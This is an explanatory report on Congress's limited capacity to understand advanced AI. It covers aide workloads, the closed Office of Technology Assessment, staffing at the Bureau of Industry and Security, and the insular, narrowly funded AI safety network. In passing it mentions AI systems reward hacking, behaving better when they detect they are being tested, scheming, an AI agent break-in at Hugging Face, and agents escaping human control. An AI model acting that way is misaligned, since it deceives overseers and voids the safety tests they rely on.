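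His payroll data also show fewer people starting congressional careers. The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Over 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025, but only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or come back. Interns can answer the mail, but when they replace junior aides, fewer people stay long enough to become legislative directors.

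*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that 81% of the senior staff who answered a survey in late 2023 said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. Only 138 of about 2,700 people replied, so the exact percentage means little. It could be too high if unhappy staff were keener to answer, or too low if the most overwhelmed didn't open the email.

### Why issues wait in a queue

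The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner gave a more general account of the problem in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). People can think seriously about only a few things at a time, and organisations get around this by dividing the work. Committees and agencies, each working on its own subjects, can together handle hundreds at once. But a major change usually needs the attention of party leaders, the full chamber or the president, and they can take up only a few subjects at a time, so the others have to wait.

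Leaders don't take up problems in order of importance. Warnings about a problem can build up for years while they deal with something else, until a crisis, a scandal or a new way of describing the problem gets their attention. The government then often responds all at once. Jones and Baumgartner tested this on decades of federal budgets. They found many tiny yearly changes in spending, few moderate ones, and far more huge ones than a normal bell curve would produce. If officials had adjusted spending steadily as information came in, most changes would have been moderate and very large ones would have been rare.

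AI has followed this pattern fairly closely. Laboratory warnings drew questions from a few members in 2025, but the Hawley hearing came only after the Hugging Face break-in. The Belfer Center gives a similar example from 2005, when Hurricane Katrina led the House to create a special committee that held nine public hearings.

During a crisis, aides may also have to draft press releases in time they could have spent reading about AI. Between 16 September and 3 October 2025, congressional offices issued more than 860 press releases that mentioned the government shutdown, by LegiStorm's count.

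The theory is better at explaining sudden changes than at predicting them, and it doesn't predict which warning will get through or whether the response will be any good. AI researchers often explain a risk to an aide, get an intelligent reply and then see nothing happen for a year. The theory suggests that the aide may have understood every word but had no way to move the subject up the member's list of priorities.

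### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had an office dedicated to studying subjects before Congress had to deal with them, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972. Committee leaders requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. According to Transformer, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. It gave some advice quickly, while in-depth studies could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The committee that requested a study got the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

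Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) didn't have to know everything, because each project team worked with a panel of outside experts who had different backgrounds and interests, as the Brennan Center for Justice describes in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). During the debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and used models to show two committees what different provisions would do. A similar analysis for AI policy might estimate how many Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad under each version of an export bill.

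The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost $22 million a year when it closed in 1995, about $45 million in today's money. Newt Gingrich, the new Republican Speaker of the House, had promised a smaller government. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that the closure favoured ignorance and private industry. Critics at the time said the office was slow and duplicated other agencies' work.

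The wider cuts suggest that the OTA was not the only target. By Petersen's count, House committee staff fell 35%, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. Moran could still be right about the effect, whatever Gingrich intended, because Congress lost both its technology office and a third of the House committee staff, who might have done some of the same work. Committee staffing never recovered, and was at 1,170 in 2023.

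### What Congress has instead

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took on much of the OTA's old mission in 2019, when it set up a science and technology team. The Brennan Center reports that the team grew from 49 people to 129 in 2022 and 157 in August 2023. Between 2019 and 2022 it produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers. The OTA averaged about 33 reports a year, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the documents differ in length and the GAO team also supports oversight of federal science programmes. Kevin Kosar, the think-tank scholar who has studied Congress's need for expertise, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

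According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service has about 400 policy analysts and attorneys to cover all subjects, fewer than one per member of Congress. It lost more than 27% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, while the GAO lost nearly 35%. The service also stopped lending its experts to committees, though House appropriators have considered reviving the practice. Such loans would suit AI well because a committee could have a specialist on hand for the six months it spent writing a bill.

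Both parties trust these agencies, an advantage outside experts can't easily copy. The Brennan Center cites research in which even the most ideological staffers trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. An AI researcher with a strong argument may therefore do better by convincing one analyst at the Congressional Research Service than by visiting 50 offices.

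In a 2016 survey reported in the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. Only 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy.

More recent results look better. Goldschmidt reports that the share of staff who were very satisfied with their access to expertise rose by 20 percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Fulcrum's *How to fix Congress* adds that satisfaction more than doubled. If both figures describe the same measure, the share was below 20% in 2022 and between 20% and 40% in 2023. So satisfaction improved, but it may not have ended much above the 24% of 2016. Few people answered the 2023 survey, and the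 questions covered expertise on every subject, so staff who work on AI could be more or less satisfied than the rest.

### The case for rebuilding it

Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern OTA would cost close to $100 million a year. He also thinks it would need a different design, because committees have less power than they did in the 1990s. An office that answered only to committee leaders would not serve many of the people who now shape bills.

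The Belfer Center proposes a new agency with shared staff that any office could consult. Leaders from both parties and both chambers would oversee it, and it would set out policy options instead of recommending one. The Brennan Center proposes a cheaper hub inside the GAO's existing team, which would keep a record of what experts had told Congress, set up standing advisory councils and connect members with researchers. Congress could also spend the money on its own offices. At the median salary for a legislative assistant, $100 million would pay for about 1,250 more assistants, or more than two per member, not counting benefits.

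For AI, a central office looks like a better use of the money than an expert in each member's office. There are not 535 people who understand both chip design and legislation and want to work in Congress for $80,000 a year, but there may well be 20, and all 535 members could call them. A central expert can't sit beside a member during a vote, though, so the advice still has to reach an aide with time to use it. The Belfer Center wants Congress to fund both the central office and members' own staff, and to abolish the cap on office staff.

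Speed is the most obvious objection. A study that takes 18 months would be nearly useless for describing what AI can do, because METR's record time horizon has grown so quickly. Supporters reply that a new office could write short briefs as well as long studies. Germany, which kept its own version of the OTA, had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Six months is still slow for tracking capabilities, but fast enough for questions whose basic considerations change much less, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage.

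The members who oversee such an office could also use it for their own purposes. A chair might ask only convenient questions, or a party might threaten to cut the budget after an unwelcome finding. A balanced board makes it harder for one party to take control, but it may also lead staff to write reports so cautious that nobody objects to them. Outside advisers may have conflicts of interest, since many of the people who know most about AI work for companies with a stake in the rules. The Brennan Center proposes screening advisers for these conflicts. Screening would help reveal undisclosed interests, but a panel on advanced AI that excluded everyone with ties to the industry would lose much of its expertise.

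Voters are another obstacle, because many think Congress already has too many staff. Kosar points out that the legislative branch accounts for a tiny share of federal spending. The Brennan Center puts it at less than 1% of discretionary spending outside defence. These points are a good response to worries about the deficit, but a weaker one to a member's fear that an opponent will run an advert about politicians voting more money for themselves.

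The hardest objection is that members might not use the advice. Kosar says Congress could fund its support agencies more generously but doesn't seem to want to. The Brennan Center argues that better technical advice could have stopped Congress from spending nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a "virtual fence" of border sensors and cameras that Boeing had not tested properly. But this example can also support the objection, because GAO auditors were already telling Congress about delays and software problems in 2007, and the programme ran for several more years.

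Supporters can point to research, cited by the Brennan Center, that found bills containing research language were 2.2 times more likely to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. But the research language may not be the cause, because sponsors with good staff probably write better-researched bills and are also better at getting them passed.

Neutral advice probably helps most before the parties take fixed positions. At a 2017 House hearing on climate change, Republicans invited three sceptics of the scientific consensus, and Democrats responded by looking for the loudest opposing witness. Another careful report would have made little difference to that hearing. For this reason, the Brennan Center suggests starting with newer subjects such as AI. In late 2026 both parties still had members on several sides of the AI debate, so neutral advice still had a chance to work, though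 perhaps not for long.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

Federal agencies can employ specialists who stay with one subject for years, which few congressional aides get to do, but agencies can also be understaffed. BIS, which controls exports of AI chips, had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and between 500 and 600 staff. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, complained that the bureau's budget was about the cost of a few fighter jets. Congress raised it to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, a 23% increase.

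The bureau handled 37,943 licence applications in fiscal year 2023 and took 38 days on average, according to figures that Reuters published in August 2025. That is about 150 applications every working day, or nearly 70 a year for each employee, including those who investigate smuggling or write rules instead of processing licences. The figures predate many of the current chip rules, so today's load could be quite different.

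The applications also vary in difficulty, which an average doesn't show. Many are routine, but one for thousands of AI chips may require an official to work out who owns a data centre in Malaysia, who will rent its computers and whether the chips could end up elsewhere. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres adds cases of this kind. If the AI Overwatch Act became law, bureau staff would also have to write the notices to Congress required by the act and answer lawmakers' questions about them.

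Staff numbers are only part of the problem. Reuters reported in the same article that turmoil at the bureau had stalled thousands of applications. A bigger budget can pay for more licensing officers, but they still need managers who will let them make decisions.

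## How did AI safety research come to be discussed inside a small network?

Overloaded aides and understaffed agencies have to get much of their knowledge of advanced AI from outsiders. Many of the outsiders who inform them about its most severe risks belong to the AI safety network, which consists of researchers, funders, non-profits and online forums. Many of its members share donors, employers and friends. Two members, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, testified to the Senate in September.

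*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer in late 2025, gives the fullest account of how the network closed itself off. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the network's largest donor, so the article isn't an outsider's view. But it is quite critical of the field and doesn't read like promotion.

### From a fringe idea to a field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and people lose control of the process. Many prominent researchers credit his writing, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

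Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made similar worries more respectable. In a 2003 paper, he popularised the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal gives it no reason to stop.

Most academics were not interested in AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

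There were exceptions. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for the subject at Berkeley. The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of the philosophers' worries into tasks for ordinary machine learning researchers (Roytburg and Miller, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025). One task was to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, helped write the paper.

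Federal science agencies had little interest in funding full-time AI safety research, so non-profits turned to donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The movement had started with causes such as malaria nets, and its donors took AI risk seriously earlier than most others did. Later, the cost of training AI models also drew researchers away from universities. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and many researchers felt they had to work at an AI company to study the newest models.

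The companies and non-profits cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues and partners in the same office or at a leading AI company.

Some of the isolation was deliberate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) explains that many in the field preferred to talk to executives and policymakers in private, because publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to worry, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*, brought the risk to a wide audience but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

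### How a finding travels

Suppose a researcher at a Berkeley non-profit finds that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. She messages a few friends at AI companies, and one of them spots a flaw in the experiment. After fixing it, she writes a post for LessWrong, a forum for the "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's ideas, and gets detailed comments the same day. Someone promotes the post to the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site run by the same team. She then puts a longer version on a preprint server, where researchers share papers before peer review, and summarises it on Twitter.

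If she also submits the paper to a conference, she will present it months later, when most of the audience has already seen it. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that this is now normal for important machine learning papers of every kind.

A researcher with the same result inside an AI company might not be able to post it even on LessWrong. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

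A linguistics professor who follows only conference proceedings would miss the Berkeley finding for months, or entirely if the researcher never submitted it. A congressional aide with ten hours a month for AI is unlikely to spend them on LessWrong. Both could read the post for free, unlike many journal articles, but they would have to know it exists and understand its vocabulary.

The habit also limits what insiders see. A commenter on *You should go to ML conferences* observes that people in AI often spend many hours a week following news on Twitter, while some consider a 90-minute poster session a waste of time. At a poster session, they might meet someone whose work their friends don't share on Twitter.

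### Who can join the Alignment Forum

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post and comment there without review. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, last updated in August 2021, put the membership at 50 to 100 and said that it would not grow quickly. Candidates write about alignment on LessWrong, and members promote the posts they like. The administrators may offer membership to someone whose posts are consistently promoted, usually after several members have become excited about that person's work. There is no exam or list of qualifications, and doing alignment research for a living, even very well, isn't enough.

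The bar for membership is high because each member can promote anyone else's post to the forum, a role more like an editor's than an author's. Most people whose posts appear there are not members.

Non-members can submit work directly, and it appears on LessWrong while they wait for a decision. The forum promises to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. It made this easier in 2021, after evident problems. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) recalls applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. The student's co-author was a member and could post their joint work, but the student could not answer comments on it.

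A moderator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?* that the main test would be whether the moderators would reliably promote the candidate's comments, but found it harder to say what makes a comment good enough. The forum accepts that it will miss some good work so that researchers can expect to find every post interesting. This seems reasonable for a working group, but people who think the members are asking the wrong questions will probably find it harder to impress them. One safety researcher looked through about 20 recent posts and judged that all of them, apart from newsletters and a retrospective, came from the same broad viewpoint.

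### Who pays

In late 2025 Transformer counted more than $205 million in grants that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had made since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The total is now much higher. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The foundation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Transformer's count ended earlier and covered somewhat different grants.

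*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient Giving with other donors. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
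| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

Six smaller funders add a few tens of millions each year. By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026. Some grants appear twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large sum.

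A foundation that pays for half a field can shape it without telling anyone what to conclude. Researchers can guess which topics it likes, and groups it turns down have few other funders to turn to. These figures can't show whether grantees hold back criticism, though Transformer's article is a small piece of evidence that they don't always do so.

Staff also move within the network. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. When Transformer's article came out, Christiano was head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

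A reporter chose these examples rather than counting every case, and any small speciality would produce some like them. The people Transformer spoke to generally thought researchers handled the conflicts in good faith. Outsiders can't easily check this, which matters when METR tests the models of companies where its staff used to work.

### What counting papers and posts can show

Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety researchers collaborate with people in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals mostly with present harms, such as biased hiring software. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

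Other results in the same study make the split look less stark. About half of those authors counted as "mixed" because their papers contained terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize a few well-connected people, since the top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration would appear in any network of this shape, regardless of who belonged to which camp.

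*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, split about evenly between the two fields. An AI model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's ideas, and 95.4% fell into a category called "disengagement". A paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field, so the label doesn't necessarily mean a refusal to engage. A paper on how a model stores facts, for example, has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring.

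How the two teams collected papers may tell us as much about how closed the field is as their percentages do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers because so much new safety work first appears in preprints and blog posts. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out, so their sample excludes much of the work that the network discusses most. Both studies measure only the distance between safety and ethics research, so they don't show how closely safety researchers are connected to Congress.

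Another project tried to map the discussion on Twitter. It began with about 50 hand-picked accounts and worked outwards through the accounts they followed, ranking people partly by who followed them. An AI model then summarised the views of roughly 740 leading accounts and sorted them into five groups. These ranged from people who think superintelligence will kill everyone by default to people who want to build AGI as fast as possible, and included sceptics who doubt that language models will lead to AGI. The wider conversation therefore includes a good deal of open disagreement. But a map that starts from chosen insiders will miss communities they don't follow. The project also didn't report how often members of the five groups follow people in the other groups, so its results can't be used to test whether the network is closed.

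The same project counted the websites that people linked to and compared a hand-picked set of long essays on AI's future. A companion analysis used posts from Bluesky and Truth Social to compare how the political left and right talk about AI, so it provides little information about the network. One of the people behind the project described the work as exploratory and fairly low-effort.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used fieldwork to study how people come to think alike, which counts like these can't explain. It covered career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might get career advice from one organisation in the network, learn its arguments on a forum and win a prize for extending them. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study also found a heavy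 reliance on trust and reputation. Fieldwork can show how this happens, but it can't measure how many people are affected.

### The case for a small network

Hobbhahn's defence is that conferences are too slow. Even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, and he told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The rapid growth in METR's time horizons gives his argument some support.

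Trust also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said he had to vet strangers from the internet but could simply message people he already knew. Coefficient Giving also acted quickly when it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

Peer review in computer science is also worse than its reputation outside the field. Reviewing is dense, unpaid work, and enough reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, condemned the practice in its ethics rules. A careful critic on LessWrong may well give an author better comments, and everyone can read them. The Alignment Forum's founders argued that such feedback matters most in a young field whose researchers don't yet agree on the basic questions.

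Krueger's post *Publish or perish* (2023) urged safety researchers to write for academic venues. In the comments, one researcher defended specialist writing more generally, arguing that climate modellers should spend most of their time improving their models and discussing them in the field's jargon, while others explain the results to the public. The researcher had reached many neuroscientists without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on the subject. Another commenter answered that this took unusual initiative, and that most people in the community would do better with a paper.

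### The case against it

Krueger recounts the excuses that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. He suspects that avoiding publication also protects them by keeping more skilled competitors from finding their mistakes. Commenters thought boredom with academic formatting was a more likely explanation. The motive makes little difference to an outsider who wants the work checked.

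Researchers have already wasted some effort because of this isolation. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what the individual parts of a model compute. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for this research "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2024, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe also pointed to incentives, listing free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients.

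Groupthink could do more damage, but it is harder to prove. In 2025 a team of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape language research 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They noted that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon. A shared belief can still be true, though, and the Hugging Face break-in was fairly close to what the scheming papers had warned about.

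Even the independent investigation of that incident involved someone from the network. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped conduct it, and he was one of the few people with the skills to do so. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood.

Insiders make many of the same complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and insularity was among the mistakes they named most often. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders struggle to tell good intentions from a pursuit of power. The interviewees reached no consensus, and 17 people chosen by one interviewer can't represent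 a whole field. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* thought the interviewees were unusually close to Open Philanthropy.

The jargon divides people too. A summary of the same interviews, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, warns that terms such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe) and "x-risk" (existential risk) can sound cultish. A commenter replied that "x-risk" describes something that deserves a name, and that people who use the term should get better at explaining it. Both could be right, since a term can be useful among colleagues and still put off outsiders.

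*Whose Safety?* (2026) discusses a more hostile argument from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas, including effective altruism, to a second wave of eugenics. The origin of these ideas doesn't determine whether AI agents can escape human control. But the critics also complain that a small group has decided whose safety counts, and that is harder to dismiss when the people AI already harms are mostly absent from the discussion.

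### After the warnings reached the news

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. For years, researchers had shared such estimates mostly with one another.

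This did not bring the public into the discussion behind the estimates. Axios describes a "probabilistic dialect" in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while a passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker would refuse to board. Someone could be alarmed by Coxon's post without knowing how Hubinger arrived at his number.

The network's attitude to publicity had already begun to change. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a popular book, and in February they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Others still have doubts. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a mass movement would take up every complaint about AI and stop talking about extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls this view "anti-politics", arguing that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up.

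Universities have changed more. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a public list of open problems and points them to a collection of computer-checked proofs. An unknown mathematician with a valid proof doesn't need someone at the Alignment Forum to vouch for it. But this helps only with problems that can be solved by proof, and predicting what an AI agent will do in a real company's systems mostly can't be.

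Many of the newcomers still enter through the same organisations. *Math for AI safety* directs beginners to MATS and lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British government's AI Security Institute among its four funders. Tsimerman's institute got its first grant from Coefficient Giving. More of the network is now in universities, but a few donors still pay for most of it.

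It is too early to say whether the newcomers will work and argue with people outside the network more than their predecessors did. Both studies of published papers stop in 2025. *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, still calls the community insular but relies on a description from 2023. The funding estimates cover 2026 and show some new money from outside effective altruism, most of it from the OpenAI Foundation. That foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so researchers who took its grants to rely less on Coefficient Giving would then depend on a donor whose wealth rises and falls with an AI company's value.

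## Why do technical arguments weaken on the way from experts to officials?

An argument from the AI safety network usually passes through an aide, a memo and a short meeting before a member of Congress acts on it, and it can lose something at each step. Often the lost part doesn't matter, but sometimes the member judges a different argument from the one the researcher made.

This happened in public when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. According to CNN (2023), Altman replied that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be". He later said his biggest fear was that AI would "cause significant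 harm to the world". The Japan Times (2023) contrasted this with Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" of millions of workers losing their jobs.

### Unfamiliar steps and misleading words

Senators have long dealt with unemployment, but extinction caused by a machine is several steps away from anything they normally work on. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), which gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist will probably find that persuasive, because physicists learn to value simple explanations. Other listeners may need the biologist to go back further and explain why simplicity counts as evidence. Yudkowsky thinks people explaining something tend to go back one step when they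 need to go back two or more.

He blames this on human evolution in small bands, where everyone had the same background knowledge. That explanation is speculative, but his advice doesn't depend on it.

Suppose a researcher tells an aide that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. To understand why this matters, the aide needs to know that companies use tests before release to decide whether a model is safe. The aide also has to realise that good behaviour during a test may then be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, or the finding will sound like good news.

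Ordinary words with a special meaning can cause more trouble than obvious jargon. An aide who meets "mechanistic interpretability" knows to look it up. In November 2023 Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, sent a five-page statement to Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios" (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*). He warns repeatedly of "loss-of-control" but never defines it. A senator could picture a drone that flies off course, or a company that struggles to shut down a faulty chatbot. Bourgon is worried about something much worse, since he goes on to call human extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI too early.

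### Length and evidence

One advocate counted nine emails about AI safety in a single week, averaging 2,699 words each. One included a strong recommendation for a six-hour podcast. Reading all nine emails at 250 words a minute would take about 97 minutes. An aide with 10 hours a month for AI has about two and a half hours a week, so the emails would take up nearly two thirds of that time.

Busy people skim and often miss the caveats. Bourgon says near the bottom of the third page that present-day AI systems do not pose an existential threat. An aide who read only his opening summary and recommendations would miss this.

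An aide who finds an argument convincing also needs something to cite. In December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would be able to fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes their complaint that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and haven't been improved by criticism from subject experts. The signatories included Jay Obernolte, who later helped write the draft Great American AI Act.

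A senator can't reassure a sceptical colleague by saying that several pseudonymous LessWrong commenters found no mistakes, even if, as researchers could argue, comments there are often better than peer review. Bourgon's statement has a similar weakness. It links to ten other pages, including a *New Yorker* article, a Wikipedia entry, a podcast transcript and a RAND working paper, but to no peer-reviewed journal article. For the claim that alignment is far from solved, he relies on MIRI's own assessment. Many trade associations send Congress statements with thinner sourcing, but they usually want a tax credit or a rule change, and it is easier to accept weak evidence for those than for a warning of extinction.

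### Probabilities, requests and slogans

An official who has worked with hurricane forecasts is used to probabilities. But nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of human extinction is over 10% in the way that forecasters can check how often their 10% forecasts come true. Hearing which findings the estimate depends on, and what result would make Hubinger halve it, would help an official more than the number alone.

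The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gives two reasons why probability estimates may not lead to action. He cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who thought that decision makers can usually list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. Haas adds that officials who do get probabilities may use them to justify waiting, so that someone else is responsible later. Someone who wants action can call a 10% risk of extinction intolerable, while someone who wants to wait can point out that the odds of survival are nine to one.

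Some technical arguments don't include a request that an official could carry out. The result can be a bill like Raja Krishnamoorthi's on AGI alignment, which nobody yet knows how to comply with. Regardless of who suggested its wording, a researcher could have proposed a requirement that companies can meet next year, such as reporting every serious incident to a federal agency.

Bourgon had the opposite problem. He made about a dozen requests, from a bigger budget for the Commerce Department to a global coalition that would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI. Congress could do the first on its own, but the second would need many other governments to agree. An aide who could get only one request into a bill wouldn't know which to choose.

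Members of Congress also need arguments they can repeat to constituents. Josh Hawley's "if you break it, you pay for it" works well because any voter understands it. The easiest part of Bourgon's statement to repeat at a town hall is about his wife, whose graphic design business may soon collapse because of AI image generators. But that story is about losing a livelihood, so a senator who retold it would be making Blumenthal's argument instead of MIRI's.

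Public disagreement among experts also makes it harder for their arguments to persuade officials. In their letter, House members also complained that researchers disagreed about the field's scope, taxonomies and definitions, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*. A member who hears both Paul Christiano and Ramez Naam can quote whichever is more convenient or wait for them to settle their disagreement. Experts could reduce this problem by explaining exactly where they differ. For example, someone who shares Naam's doubts about the pace of progress might still want companies to report break-ins by AI agents.

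### One statement at four lengths

Bourgon's statement is a useful example to shorten because he wrote it for senators, mostly in plain English, with a summary on the first page. He argues that developers will probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, that people will lose control of it if developers understand it no better than they do now, and that the United States can sharply reduce the risk. To agree with all three claims, a reader has to accept at least seven premises.

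| Premise | Support in the statement |
| --- | --- |
| AI could match people at most mental tasks within ten years | Recent progress in chatbots and the forecasts of a growing number of researchers |
| Progress will not stop at the human level | Chess, where computers quickly overtook people |
| Very capable systems will have goals of their own | Almost none, since Bourgon takes it for granted |
| Developers cannot yet control those goals | An interview with Geoffrey Hinton and MIRI's own assessment |
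| People could not stop a system whose goals conflicted with theirs | A remark by Hinton and a comparison with species that humans have wiped out |
| Companies will not stop by themselves | The money at stake and the weakness of voluntary commitments |
| Governments can control AI by controlling chips | The difficulty of building advanced AI without expensive hardware |

Suppose a sympathetic senator thinks that each premise is 90% likely to be true, given the ones before it. The chance that all seven are true is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 48%. A researcher who gives each one 99% ends up at 93%. They barely disagree about any single step, but one finds the whole argument nearly certain and the other thinks it is a toss-up. (The senator may still have good reason to act, since a 48% chance of extinction is far more than most people would accept.)

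The third and fifth premises have the weakest support, and they are also the ones a newcomer is most likely to object to. A senator would probably ask why people couldn't just switch the system off, and Bourgon doesn't answer that.

A two-page memo would have room for the main claims and a few reasons for each. An aide might open it like this:

> Within ten years, companies may build AI systems that outperform people at most mental work. Today's systems do not threaten human survival. MIRI, a research non-profit, believes human extinction is the most likely result if companies build the more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control their goals. It wants an international agreement not to build them until scientists broadly agree that doing so is safe. Congress could start with a register of advanced AI chips, compulsory safety tests and more money to enforce export controls.

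The same aide might later have a minute with the senator in a corridor:

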